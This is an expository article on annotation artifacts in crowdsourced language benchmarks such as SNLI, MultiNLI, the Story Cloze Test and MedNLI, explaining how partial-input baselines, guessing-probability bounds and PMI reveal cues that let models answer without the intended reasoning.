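# Annotation artifacts in crowdsourced language benchmarks, from story cloze to visual question answering

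## What an annotation artifact is and how a partial-input baseline finds one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. An annotation artifact is a regularity in those questions, left over from the way people wrote or collected them, that lets a system predict the correct answer without the reasoning the designers wanted to test. If most sentences containing "not" have the answer "false", a system can do well on those sentences by looking for "not". Researchers have found artifacts in tests of story completion, logical inference, fact-checking, reading and image understanding. They usually look for them by removing the part of each question that ought to matter and measuring how well a system still does.

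### How people build a benchmark

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is a good example because much of the work on artifacts concerns it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each of its about 570,000 items has a premise, such as "A soccer game with multiple males playing", and a hypothesis, such as "Some men are playing a sport". The system has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Here the answer is entailment.

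About 2,500 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the hypotheses through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker received the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true and one definitely false. In the instructions' example, the caption described two dogs running through a field, and a worker could write that there are animals outdoors (true), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (possible) or that the pets are sitting on a couch (false).

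The writer of a sentence therefore also supplied its label. For about a tenth of the pairs, Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers for their own labels. A label with at least three of the five votes became the gold answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. About 2% of these pairs got no majority, and the researchers left them out of their experiments.

They then split the collection into 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs, with no photo caption appearing in more than one set. This split is most of what makes a dataset a benchmark. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the method as a simple trick in which builders may do anything they like with the training set and the results are ranked on the test set.

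A score has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. With three possible labels, random guessing gets a third of the items right on average. The majority baseline is the score from always giving the most frequent answer. In SNLI it is barely better than chance (34.3% on the test set), because every worker had to write one sentence for each label. Other benchmarks are much less balanced.

### A skew in the collection

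The term "annotation artifacts" comes from Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They conjectured that the framing of a writing task affects the wording people choose, and used the term for the resulting patterns. They suggested that workers fall back on habits because they want to write quickly.

One such habit is writing that someone is sleeping. Bowman and colleagues printed a sample item that pairs a premise about a man inspecting a uniform with the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". All five workers correctly called it a contradiction. But sleeping contradicts almost any activity, and photo captions often describe activities, so the same trick works for many premises. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) counted words in SNLI hypotheses in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* and found "sleeping"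 108 times, with 88% of those in contradictions.

Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts "do not render any particular example incorrect"; the problem is that the sample as a whole leans towards certain kinds of entailment, contradiction and neutral sentence. Proofreading therefore does not help much. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people reason about examples one at a time, whereas an artifact is visible only across the whole dataset, which is where a learning algorithm finds patterns.

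### Wrong labels, leaked items and real knowledge

Three other things can distort a benchmark score, and people sometimes run them together with artifacts.

A wrong label is a fault in a single item. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched 20,986 items from seven benchmarks for answers that stronger models were less likely to agree with than weaker ones. One such item, about business etiquette in Japan, has a reference answer in which women take the lead in meetings. They also found errors carried over unchanged from earlier benchmarks to later ones. A careful reader can spot and correct a wrong label, but until then it tends to lower the better models' scores. An artifact instead gives models unearned points on items whose labels are correct. The two can occur together, though. The most common source of error Land and Bikel found was the rules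 for constructing and checking items, such as rules that count a response as correct because it meets a formal requirement. A rule like that could both mislabel items and leave a pattern across them.

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data, which lets the model recall answers. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, consider it nearly inevitable now that developers train on almost all the text they can get, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) says it is likely even when developers act in good faith. Unlike contamination, which depends on what a particular model was trained on, an artifact is part of the benchmark and helps any model that has learned the pattern, including one that has never seen the item.

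Researchers can test that difference by writing new items with the old habits in them and checking whether the advantage survives. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) wrote 368 new inference items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, so that none of their eight language models could have seen them. Some items followed the writing instructions of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that covers more kinds of text. For the others, the instructions ruled out the best-known giveaways, such as negation in contradictions. When the researchers deleted all the nouns, the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MultiNLI-style items and 37–57% on the items without giveaways. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the order reversed in all seven models they tested this way, with 42–59% kept on the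 MultiNLI-style items and 62–74% on the others. Recall cannot produce that pattern on unseen items. The direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the experiment is small, most items had their label checked by only one of the fourteen volunteers, and the items without giveaways also had longer hypotheses. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the models memorised MultiNLI itself.

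Artifacts are hardest to distinguish from true regularities of the world that the test was not meant to measure. One dataset in the survey by Poliak and colleagues contains hypotheses about whether something in a sentence was sentient. A model with no access to the premise correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. It had learned that experts are people and campaigns are not, which has little to do with annotators' habits. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different category of bias, one that is not strictly wrong as language understanding but is worth knowing about because a model can answer such items without the premise.

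Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested models on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with evidence passages. Without the passages, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. But a simple classifier trained on the questions alone did no better than the majority baseline on the three most recent test sets. The models were therefore probably using some knowledge of biomedicine rather than cues in the wording of the questions.

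Sometimes it is unclear whether a cue is an artifact or a legitimate part of the task. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat popular falsehoods, and in its current form each question has one true and one false answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, including length, hedging and the number of negation words. Without the questions, it picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Removing the count of negation words lowered accuracy the most, to 62.5%. But the questions are about misconceptions, and the truthful reply to a misconception is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this and still think that style should not reveal so much about which answer is true in a general test of truthfulness. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about what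 the test is for, and defining an artifact requires such a judgement.

### Hiding part of the item

The standard tool is the partial-input baseline, a model that receives only part of each item. Feng and colleagues set out the procedure in four steps, to which the comparison at the end is a necessary fifth:

1. Choose which part of the item to keep, for example the hypothesis without the premise.
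2. Remove everything else from every training item and every test item.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items.
4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test items.
5. Compare that accuracy with the majority baseline.

A model trained on whole items may do badly on partial ones only because it was never trained on them, so researchers train the baseline from scratch on partial items. They test it on unseen items because any sufficiently large model can memorize its training answers, and only a pattern that recurs in new items will raise the test score.

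Comparing a partial-input score with the majority baseline, which always gives the most frequent answer, is easy to skip but can change the conclusion. Poliak and colleagues ran a hypothesis-only baseline on ten inference datasets. Its score reveals a problem on SNLI, where it reached 69.0% against a majority baseline of 34.3%, but not on a dataset that tests the effect of adding or removing an adjective, where both baselines scored 85.3%.

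### The best possible score, and a worked example

Suppose someone knew exactly how often each visible part goes with each answer. How well could they do without the rest of the item? Call the visible part *u* and the gold answer *y*, and let *P(u, y)* be the probability that a randomly drawn item has both. For any given *u*, the best policy is to name the answer that most often accompanies it. Adding up over all the visible parts gives the highest accuracy that anyone could reach from them:

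$$A_{\max} = \sum_{u} \max_{y} P(u, y)$$

The same quantity is used outside language testing. *Quantum Information Processing with Finite Resources* (2015) writes it slightly differently and calls it the "guessing probability" of an observer with partial information. It can never fall below the majority baseline, because the observer can always ignore the visible part, *u*, and name the most common answer. If *u* carries no information about the answer, the guessing probability equals the majority baseline.

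In an invented collection of 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, 30 contain a negation: 24 contradictions, 3 entailments and 3 neutrals. Let *u* record only whether a hypothesis contains a negation.

| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Total | Correct with the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 24 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 24 |
| No negation | 76 | 97 | 97 | 270 | 97 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 121 |

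The best rule is to answer "contradiction" when there is a negation and "entailment" otherwise ("neutral" would work equally well). Without using any premise, this rule gets 24 + 97 = 121 of the 300 right, or 40.3%, compared with 33.3% by chance.

The gain is only seven points, even though 80% of the negated hypotheses are contradictions, because just one hypothesis in ten contains a negation. The 80% figure is realistic, since Poliak and colleagues found that 84% of the uses of "no" in SNLI hypotheses were in contradictions. Real giveaway words are also individually rare, as Gururangan and colleagues note, so a high partial-input score has to come from many cues. Suppose that 40 of the remaining 270 hypotheses contain a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"), and that 30 of these are neutral, 5 entailed and 5 contradictory. The best rule now gets 24 + 30 + 92 = 146 right, or 48.7%.

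The example also shows that the fault lies in how negation is distributed across the labels, and that it can exist even when every label is right. If the 30 negated hypotheses had been split evenly, 10 to each label, with the totals unchanged, guessing from negation would give 10 + 90 = 100 correct answers, which is chance again.

### Why a trained baseline gives only a lower bound

Counting is enough when there are only two kinds of visible part, but it fails with whole sentences because most occur only once in a collection. Each sentence would then seem to determine its own label perfectly, and the formula, applied to the raw counts, would give a result close to 100% for almost any dataset. Researchers therefore train a model and test it on new items. The model is one guessing rule, and no rule can beat *A*<sub>max</sub> except by luck in the draw of test items, but a model can easily score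 lower. In the invented collection, a model that considered only the length of a hypothesis might score 33.3% even though the negation cue was available.

The same thing happens with real data. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% on SNLI hypotheses with fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. Feng and colleagues later got 70.1% on the same hypotheses with BERT, a larger neural network pretrained on a lot of text, because the stronger model could use more of the information in them.

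Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, explain the gap by separating the information in a text from the information a given family of models can use. An encrypted film review contains, in the mathematical sense, as much information about whether the critic liked the film as the original does, but a model that cannot decrypt it cannot use that information. They also note that if one family of models includes another, the larger family will find the task at least as easy. A score well above the majority baseline is therefore good evidence that the visible part predicts the answer, but a score close to the baseline may only mean that the model was too weak to find the pattern. A partial-input baseline also cannot detect patterns that appear only when both parts of the item are present.

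## Story endings: right and wrong sentences written in different styles

In 2017, a year before the SNLI studies introduced the term "annotation artifacts", three groups of researchers found that they could answer most of the questions in a test of story understanding correctly without reading the stories. The test's designers had taken more precautions than most, so the test is a useful example of what precautions can miss.

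*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Story Cloze Test. In a cloze exercise, the reader fills in a blank. Each item in the test gives the first four sentences of a story about everyday life and two possible fifth sentences, and the system has to choose the one that fits. In one item, Karen's new roommate invites her to a concert, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate".

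In an earlier test, systems had to guess an event missing from a story, but they could score very well by always naming the most frequent event. Mostafazadeh and colleagues wanted a test that shallow methods could not solve.

### The precautions, and why they missed the problem

The Story Cloze Test was built from ROCStories, a collection of 49,255 five-sentence stories written by 932 paid crowd workers. Workers were given 13,500 of the stories without the last sentence and wrote a right and a wrong ending for each. The same worker wrote both, so that personal style wouldn't give the answer away. Both endings had to involve a character from the story and be realistic when read alone. Three more workers rated each full story for coherence, and an item was kept only if all three gave the top rating to the version with the right ending and the middle rating to the version with the wrong one.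 That left 3,742 items, half for validation and half for testing, and people answered all of them correctly.

The researchers also tried nine automatic baselines. One chose the ending that shared more phrases with the story, another chose the ending whose emotional tone matched the story's, and others used statistics on which events tend to occur together. Eight scored between 47.8% and 55.2% on the test set, where always choosing the first ending scores 51.3%. The best, a neural network trained on ROCStories to match endings to stories, reached 58.5%. Mostafazadeh and colleagues concluded that any model that did well would be "demonstrating some level of deeper story understanding".

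But none of these baselines could have detected a difference in style between right and wrong endings. Eight of them compared the endings with the story. The other ignored the story and picked the ending whose main event got more search engine hits, which meas how common an event is, not how a worker phrases it. None had learned from examples of wrong endings either, because the official training data contained only complete ROCStories with their original endings. The validation items did include wrong endings, but researchers were meant to use those only for tuning. A system trained this way couldn't learn how people write wrong endings. *Pay Attention to the Ending* (Cai, Tu and Gimpel, 2017) describes the task as outlier detection, in which a system learns what proper endings look like and then has to spot the one that doesn't belong.

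An experiment by Mihaylov and Frank (2017), in *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, fits this explanation. They trained a neural network using the last sentences of other ROCStories as wrong endings. It scored close to chance on the real test, even when they borrowed only endings that shared nouns and pronouns with the story. The borrowed sentences may have been poor imitations of the real wrong endings, but they also lacked any style particular to wrong endings, since their writers had meant them as proper endings. A simple classifier trained on the validation items instead reached 72.4%, and still reached 70.7% with the stories removed.

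### Telling the endings apart by style

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, studied the difference in most detail. They saw that the test had produced three kinds of sentence from three slightly different writing tasks: original endings, by people finishing their own stories; right endings, by people finishing someone else's; and wrong endings, by people spoiling someone else's. They described each ending with three sorts of feature, none of which involved the story:

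- its length in words;
- sequences of one to five words, with every noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its part of speech;
- sequences of four characters, including spaces and punctuation.

Replacing content words makes the classifier rely on how a sentence is built and much less on what it is about. For example, "Karen hated her roommate" becomes a name, a past-tense verb, "her" and a common noun.

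They fed these features to logistic regression, which weights each feature, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. For right and wrong endings, they trained it on 90% of the validation set (3,366 endings) and tested it on the test set (3,742 endings). For the original endings, they drew samples of the same size from ROCStories. Chance accuracy is 50% in each comparison.

| Endings to tell apart | Accuracy |
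|---|---|
| Right and wrong | 64.5% |
| Original and right | 68.5% |
| Original and wrong | 75.6% |

The result in the middle row is perhaps the most surprising, because both kinds of ending are sensible and only the circumstances of writing differ. It is also the most open to another explanation. Different workers may have written the original and new endings, and a few workers wrote a great deal. One contributed 3,057 of the stories, and one contributed 1,461 of the 13,500 pairs of endings. Some of the 68.5% could therefore come from recognising individual writers. The comparison between right and wrong endings avoids this problem because the same worker wrote both endings in each pair.

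Original endings averaged 11 words, right endings 8.75 and wrong endings 8.47. Wrong endings contained fewer pronouns than the other two kinds and more negative words, such as "hates". The word "and" was most common in original endings and least common in wrong ones, and exclamation marks were more common in original and right endings than in wrong ones. Wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a common noun, while right endings more often contained an adjective or an infinitive. In the story about Karen, both endings begin with her name and end with "roommate", but only the right one has an adjective ("good").

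Some of these differences are matters of degree across original, right and wrong endings. Beginning with a name is a sign of a wrong ending when compared with right ones, but of a right ending when compared with original ones. Schwartz and colleagues think this partly explains why original and wrong endings are the easiest to tell apart.

They suggest that the styles differ because inventing a wrong ending puts the writer in a different state of mind, a hypothesis they say needs more work. As support, they note that earlier studies found fewer pronouns and more negative language in deceptive writing. A simpler explanation would be that workers had to keep the character, keep the sentence realistic and still break the story, and that making the character dislike or refuse something is a quick way to do all three. In another item, Gina searches for her lost phone and remembers the car, and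 the wrong ending says that she didn't want her phone anymore.

### From 64.5% to 72.4%

Each item in the test has two endings, exactly one of which is right. Schwartz and colleagues used the same classifier, which labelled endings individually, to choose between them. They kept its labels if it marked one ending right and the other wrong, and reversed the label it was less confident in if it marked both the same. This is equivalent to choosing the ending with the higher probability of being right, and it raised accuracy from 64.5% on single endings to 72.4%.

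For example, the classifier might give the right ending a 70% probability of being right and the wrong ending 60%. It would label both as right if it judged them separately, making one mistake out of two, but it would get the item correct if it compared them, because the right ending has the higher probability.

A standard calculation shows how large the gain should be. Assume that the scores of right endings and of wrong endings each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the two averages *d* standard deviations apart. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, and with the two scores in a pair independent of each other,

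$$\text{accuracy on single endings} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right), \qquad \text{accuracy on pairs} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An accuracy of 64.5% on single endings corresponds to *d* ≈ 0.74, which gives 70.0% on pairs. Most of the improvement therefore comes from comparing two noisy scores. The remaining 2.4 points may come from having the same worker write both endings. If a worker tends to begin every sentence with a name, that habit lowers both endings' scores, and the comparison cancels the effect. This pairing was a precaution against style cues, but here it probably made a different style cue slightly easier to use.

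### Adding the story back

Schwartz and colleagues then measured how much the story could add. They trained a language model, a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, on about 100,000 ROCStories. The obvious way to use it is to choose the ending with the higher probability given the story, but that got only 55% right. They did much better by choosing the ending with the higher value of

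$$\frac{p(\text{ending} \mid \text{story})}{p(\text{ending})}$$

which got 67.7%.

The numerator alone depends heavily on things that have nothing to do with the story, because each extra or rare word lowers a sentence's probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short and ordinary wrong ending has a probability of 10<sup>−11</sup> after the story and 10<sup>−13</sup> without it, while a longer right ending has 10<sup>−12</sup> after the story and 10<sup>−15</sup> without it. The wrong ending is ten times as probable after the story, but the right ending has the higher ratio, because the story makes it 1,000 times as probable and the wrong ending only 100 times.

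When the researchers gave their classifier the logarithms of the numerator, the denominator and the ratio as three extra features, accuracy rose to 75.2%. This was the best result yet on the test, and it won an eight-team contest that Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017) describe in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task*. But the stories contributed only 2.8 percentage points of that accuracy. The test's designers left open in their report whether the style features were an artifact of how they had collected the endings or a general fact about how stories end.

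### What one can tell from an ending alone

Cai and colleagues independently reached almost the same figures using a recurrent neural network with no hand-made style features. Trained on the validation set, the network scored 74.7% with the stories and 72.5% with only the endings. They argued that any serious system would have to beat the best endings-only score, which few did at the time.

They also tried some one-line rules. Choosing the ending with the more positive sentiment scored 58.7%, and choosing the longer one scored 53.2%. Choosing the one with fewer negation words scored 55.4%, even though the endings differed in this respect in only about a fifth of the items. If the remaining items were guessed at random, the rule was right about 76% of the time where it applied. One of the original baselines, from Mostafazadeh and colleagues, chose the ending whose sentiment matched the story's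 and scored 49.2%. Cai and colleagues' sentiment rule, which also used a sentiment analyser from Stanford, scored higher without using the story.

Finally, they showed 100 pairs of endings without their stories to one person who knew the task, and he chose correctly 78 times, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Some of his reasons had to do with plausibility rather than style. For example, it is more likely that glasses fixed someone's headaches than that an optometrist gave someone comfortable sneakers. The test was supposed to measure this kind of knowledge about the world, but only as people apply it to the story. So the endings-only score reflects both writing habits and common sense. The part-of-speech features of Schwartz and colleagues capture little common sense but do about as well as Cai's network, which suggests that writing habits account for a large share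 of the score.

### Collecting the endings again

Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), including two of the original designers, tried to repair the test in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*. They found more habits in the workers' writing. "Pizza", for instance, was common in wrong endings, and they thought this was because workers replaced an object in the right ending with the first ordinary thing that came to mind. Their endings-only classifier, much like that of Schwartz and colleagues, scored 71.5% on the original test. They used it to judge new ways of collecting endings for 5,000 new stories.

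In one approach, workers did the old task with added instructions to stay on the same subject, keep the two endings within two words of each other in length, and match their tone where possible. The classifier still scored 70.9%. In the other, workers started with a complete story and edited its last sentence until the story no longer made sense, without changing the length by more than three words or just inserting "not". The classifier's score was only slightly lower, at 69.5%, which suggests that it is hard to instruct people out of habits they don't notice.

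Sharma and colleagues then had three workers check every item, as before, and published the result as version 1.5, with 1,571 items each for validation and testing. Their endings-only classifier scored 64.4% on the new test set. Its advantage over chance had shrunk from 21.5 points to 14.4, so about two thirds of it remained. They acknowledge that 64.4% is still high for a model with no access to the story and that the new endings must contain other patterns.

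The repair had a larger effect on a University of Illinois system that had held the record on the original test. The system scored each ending on whether the events, emotional course and topic of the whole story were coherent, which seems to require comprehension. Its accuracy fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below that of the classifier that ignored the stories. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the system had been picking up the biases in the endings, because its features also included the endings.

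### Stronger models, and the test today

Pretrained networks soon scored much higher on the test, and they made better use of both the endings and the stories. The table compares scores from the endings alone with scores from the stories and endings together. The models in the last three rows are based on BERT, the pretrained network from the SNLI example.

| Model | Version | Endings only | With story |
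|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (Mihaylov and Frank) | Original | 70.7% | 72.4% |
| Style features, then language model added (Schwartz and colleagues) | Original | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Recurrent network (Cai and colleagues) | Original | 72.5% | 74.7% |
| BERT, smaller version (Li and colleagues) | Original | 77.9% | 88.1% |
| BERT with a module comparing the endings (Cui and colleagues) | Original | 80.6% | 90.1% |
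| The same | 1.5 | 69.1% | 82.0% |

The BERT figures come from *Story Ending Prediction by Transferable BERT* (Li, Ding and Liu, 2019) and *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019). On both versions of the test, the endings alone revealed more about the right answer than the 2017 classifiers had detected. But including the story now raised scores by about ten points or more, compared with two or three before. The earlier models had scored well while making little use of the story, but a high endings-only score did not mean that models were unable to use it.

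A second result from Li and colleagues also supports this. They trained a larger BERT on MultiNLI and then on original Story Cloze items, and it scored 91.8% on the original test and 90.3% on version 1.5. Although it had trained on items with the original stylistic differences between right and wrong endings, it lost only 1.5 points when those differences became weaker, whereas the Illinois system lost 17.

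A model can use the story without following its plot. Cui and colleagues removed one sentence at a time and found that only the fourth made much difference. Without it, accuracy fell by 6.5 points on the original test and 7.0 on version 1.5, while removing any of the first three changed the score by at most half a point. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on the original and 3.2 on version 1.5. In one of their examples, a wrestling match ends in a tie, and the wrong ending has Janet winning the first-place trophy. The last sentence of the story is enough to rule that out. Many items can therefore be answered by checking whether two neighbouring sentences agree, without understanding the plot.

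Later builders of story and event completion tests tried to remove giveaways automatically by discarding wrong endings that a classifier could spot. The Story Cloze Test is still used, mostly in translation. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) counts the multilingual version, XStoryCloze, among ten standard benchmarks. The English version no longer distinguishes between strong models. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scores 99.6% in English and 77.6% in Burmese.

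Researchers also now tend to run the test without training on it. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), for example, uses 1,511 stories in each of four languages and treats the ending with the higher average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) as the model's choice. A model scored this way gets no labelled endings, so it cannot use them to learn the style of wrong ones. Averaging corrects for length, but unlike the method Schwartz and colleagues used, it does not divide by the probability of the ending alone, so an ending made of more predictable words keeps an advantage unrelated to the story.

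Speech researchers use two spoken versions of the story cloze test, both of which appear in *GSLM2* (2026). One keeps the original wrong endings, including any stylistic patterns in them. The other uses the right ending of a different story as the wrong answer. This removes the difference in style between right and wrong answers, because workers wrote both as right endings. It also removes most of the difficulty, because an ending from another story is usually about something else.

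## Inference pairs: sentences written to fit a label

For the large inference datasets, workers wrote three sentences for each premise. This task left even clearer traces in their wording than writing two endings did in the Story Cloze Test. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses correctly labels about two thirds of them in SNLI and just over half in MultiNLI, compared with about a third by guessing.

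### How workers wrote SNLI and MultiNLI

Earlier inference datasets had trouble with labels that depended on whether two sentences described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if there was only one boat, but not if there were two. Bowman and colleagues made sure that premise and hypothesis described the same scene by asking SNLI's workers for new captions of a photo they could not see. This made the labels clearer, but it also made contradictions very easy to write, because a worker could contradict a sentence about a man by giving him almost any other activity at the same moment.

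They also let workers write freely, to get richer sentences than earlier projects had produced by editing existing ones. An FAQ page warned workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which a few had done. But as Poliak and colleagues point out, workers had no incentive to look for less obvious hypotheses.

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, introduced MultiNLI as a harder successor to SNLI. They used the same method, but gave the 387 workers premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations, instead of photo captions. The instructions had five versions, each with its own examples, but all asked for the same three kinds of sentence as SNLI's. The corpus contains 433,000 pairs. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so MultiNLI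 has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the others.

Williams and colleagues themselves noticed one of the artifacts. Pairs containing a negation were contradictions 48% of the time, and their models did slightly better on such pairs, perhaps because the models had learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

### The quickest way to write each sentence

Gururangan and colleagues illustrate the workers' habits with a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock". In the neutral one, she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family", and in the contradiction she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

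Leaving out detail is the safest way to write something true, so workers replaced "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument", "beach" with "outdoors", and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". To write something that might be true, they added a detail that the premise neither supported nor ruled out, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad"), a superlative ("favorite"), or a reason or purpose. To write something false, they denied the premise with a word like "nobody" or "nothing", or they added something incompatible with it, such as "sleeping" when the premise described an activity or "naked" when it described clothes. "Cat" is also typical of contradictions, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

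### How much the hypothesis reveals

Gururangan and colleagues trained their fastText classifier on MultiNLI's hypotheses as well as SNLI's.

| Test set | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The classifier scores almost as high on the mismatched set as on the matched one, although it had no training on the mismatched genres. Most of what it learned must therefore be about how people write true, possible and false sentences rather than about any particular subject. The lower scores on MultiNLI suggest that varied premises weaken the cues, but these scores are still far above chance.

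Poliak and colleagues found the same problem in the same year, as did Tsuchiya (2018) in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*. Tsuchiya reached 63.3% accuracy on SNLI with Naive Bayes, an even simpler method that treats each word as separate evidence and multiplies the probabilities.

### Measuring which words go with which label

To find the most telling words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label, or class:

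$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{class}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{class})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{class})}$$

The numerator is how often the word and the class occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A value of zero means no association, and a positive value means the word is more common in that class than expected.

Raw PMI favours rare words, since a word that occurs once always seems perfectly tied to one label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the count of every word in every class before calculating PMI. The invented counts below show the effect. The example uses base-2 logarithms and three classes of equal size.

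| Word | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | PMI with contradiction, raw | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody" | 900 | 50 | 50 | 1.43 | 1.21 |
| "hammock" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.09 |

Of the 1,000 uses of "nobody", 90% are in contradictions. That is 2.7 times the expected third, so its PMI is the base-2 logarithm of 2.7, or 1.43. After smoothing, the share is 1,000 out of 1,300, or 76.9%. That is 2.31 times the expected share, so the PMI falls to 1.21. "Hammock" starts with a higher PMI because all ten of its uses are in contradictions. Smoothing turns its counts into 110, 100 and 100, which is nearly an even split, so its PMI falls almost to zero.

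Even the words that point most strongly to a label are rare. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) examined about 134,000 hypotheses, a third of SNLI's training data. The most common word that strongly indicated contradiction was "sleeping", which appeared 1,747 times.

### Phrases and length

Looking only at single words misses some of the pattern. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for short phrases, including phrases with gaps, that usually came with one label. In SNLI, 96.4% of hypotheses containing "A human" are entailments. When one word separates "A" from "human", as in "A tall human", 94.1% are neutral. Both figures fit the habits described above, since "human" is a vaguer word for a man or woman and the adjective adds detail. A classifier that used only such phrases and similarly predictive single words scored 64.4% on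 SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one limited to single words.

Hypothesis length is another cue to the label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, counting punctuation marks as words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. This is consistent with workers adding details to write neutral hypotheses and leaving them out to write entailed ones. Some workers seem to have only deleted words, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The pattern is weaker in MultiNLI.

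### Did the instructions put the words in workers' heads?

The example in SNLI's instructions, about the two dogs in a field, already used "animals" and "outdoors", two of the words most typical of entailment. It also left out the number of dogs in places and included a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"). Gururangan and colleagues think the example probably primed the workers. Its false sentence contained "couch", and in the sample that Proebsting and Poliak examined, 81% of the uses of that word were in contradictions.

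The example can't explain all the artifacts, though. Its false sentence contains no negation, yet "nobody" and "no" are among the strongest signs of contradiction in SNLI. MultiNLI's workers saw different examples, and they still used vague words like "some" and "various" for entailment, "because" for neutral and "never" for contradiction. "Outdoors" is no longer prominent in MultiNLI, but the premises are no longer photo captions either, so it's unclear how much of that change is due to the new examples.

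Proebsting and Poliak gave nearly the same instructions, with the dog example, to three language models from 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Words from the example became very strong cues. In Mistral's hypotheses, "There" appeared 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments. In Llama's, 95% of the uses of "catch" were in neutral sentences. The models also produced cues that were not in the example. GPT-4, for instance, wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses, mostly in contradictions. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the three machine-written datasets and 72% on the matching part of SNLI.

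This is better evidence about models than about people. Language models tend to copy features of their prompts, and these models processed each premise separately, so they couldn't detect repetition across their outputs. SNLI may also have been in their training data, although their hypotheses shared few words with the originals.

One might still blame hurried, poorly paid workers, but doctors have similar habits. In MedNLI, physicians read sentences from the records of intensive care patients and wrote one true, one possible and one false statement about each. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, who built it, reported artifacts and attributed them to having followed the same process as SNLI. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, later got 62.6% from the hypotheses alone, where chance is 33.3%, and identified three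 strategies:

- For entailment, name the general category, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin.
- For neutral, suggest a likely cause, such as a drug overdose for a confused patient.
- For contradiction, write that everything is fine, for instance that the patient has a normal heart rhythm.

The last is the most revealing, since 83.8% of the pairs that fit it are contradictions. Patients in intensive care are seriously ill, so a statement of good health is nearly always false, much as a sentence containing "sleeping" is in SNLI. Herlihy and Rudinger found no relation between length and label. The vague, extra and opposite details seem to come from the three-label task itself, while the particular words and the lengths depend on the material.

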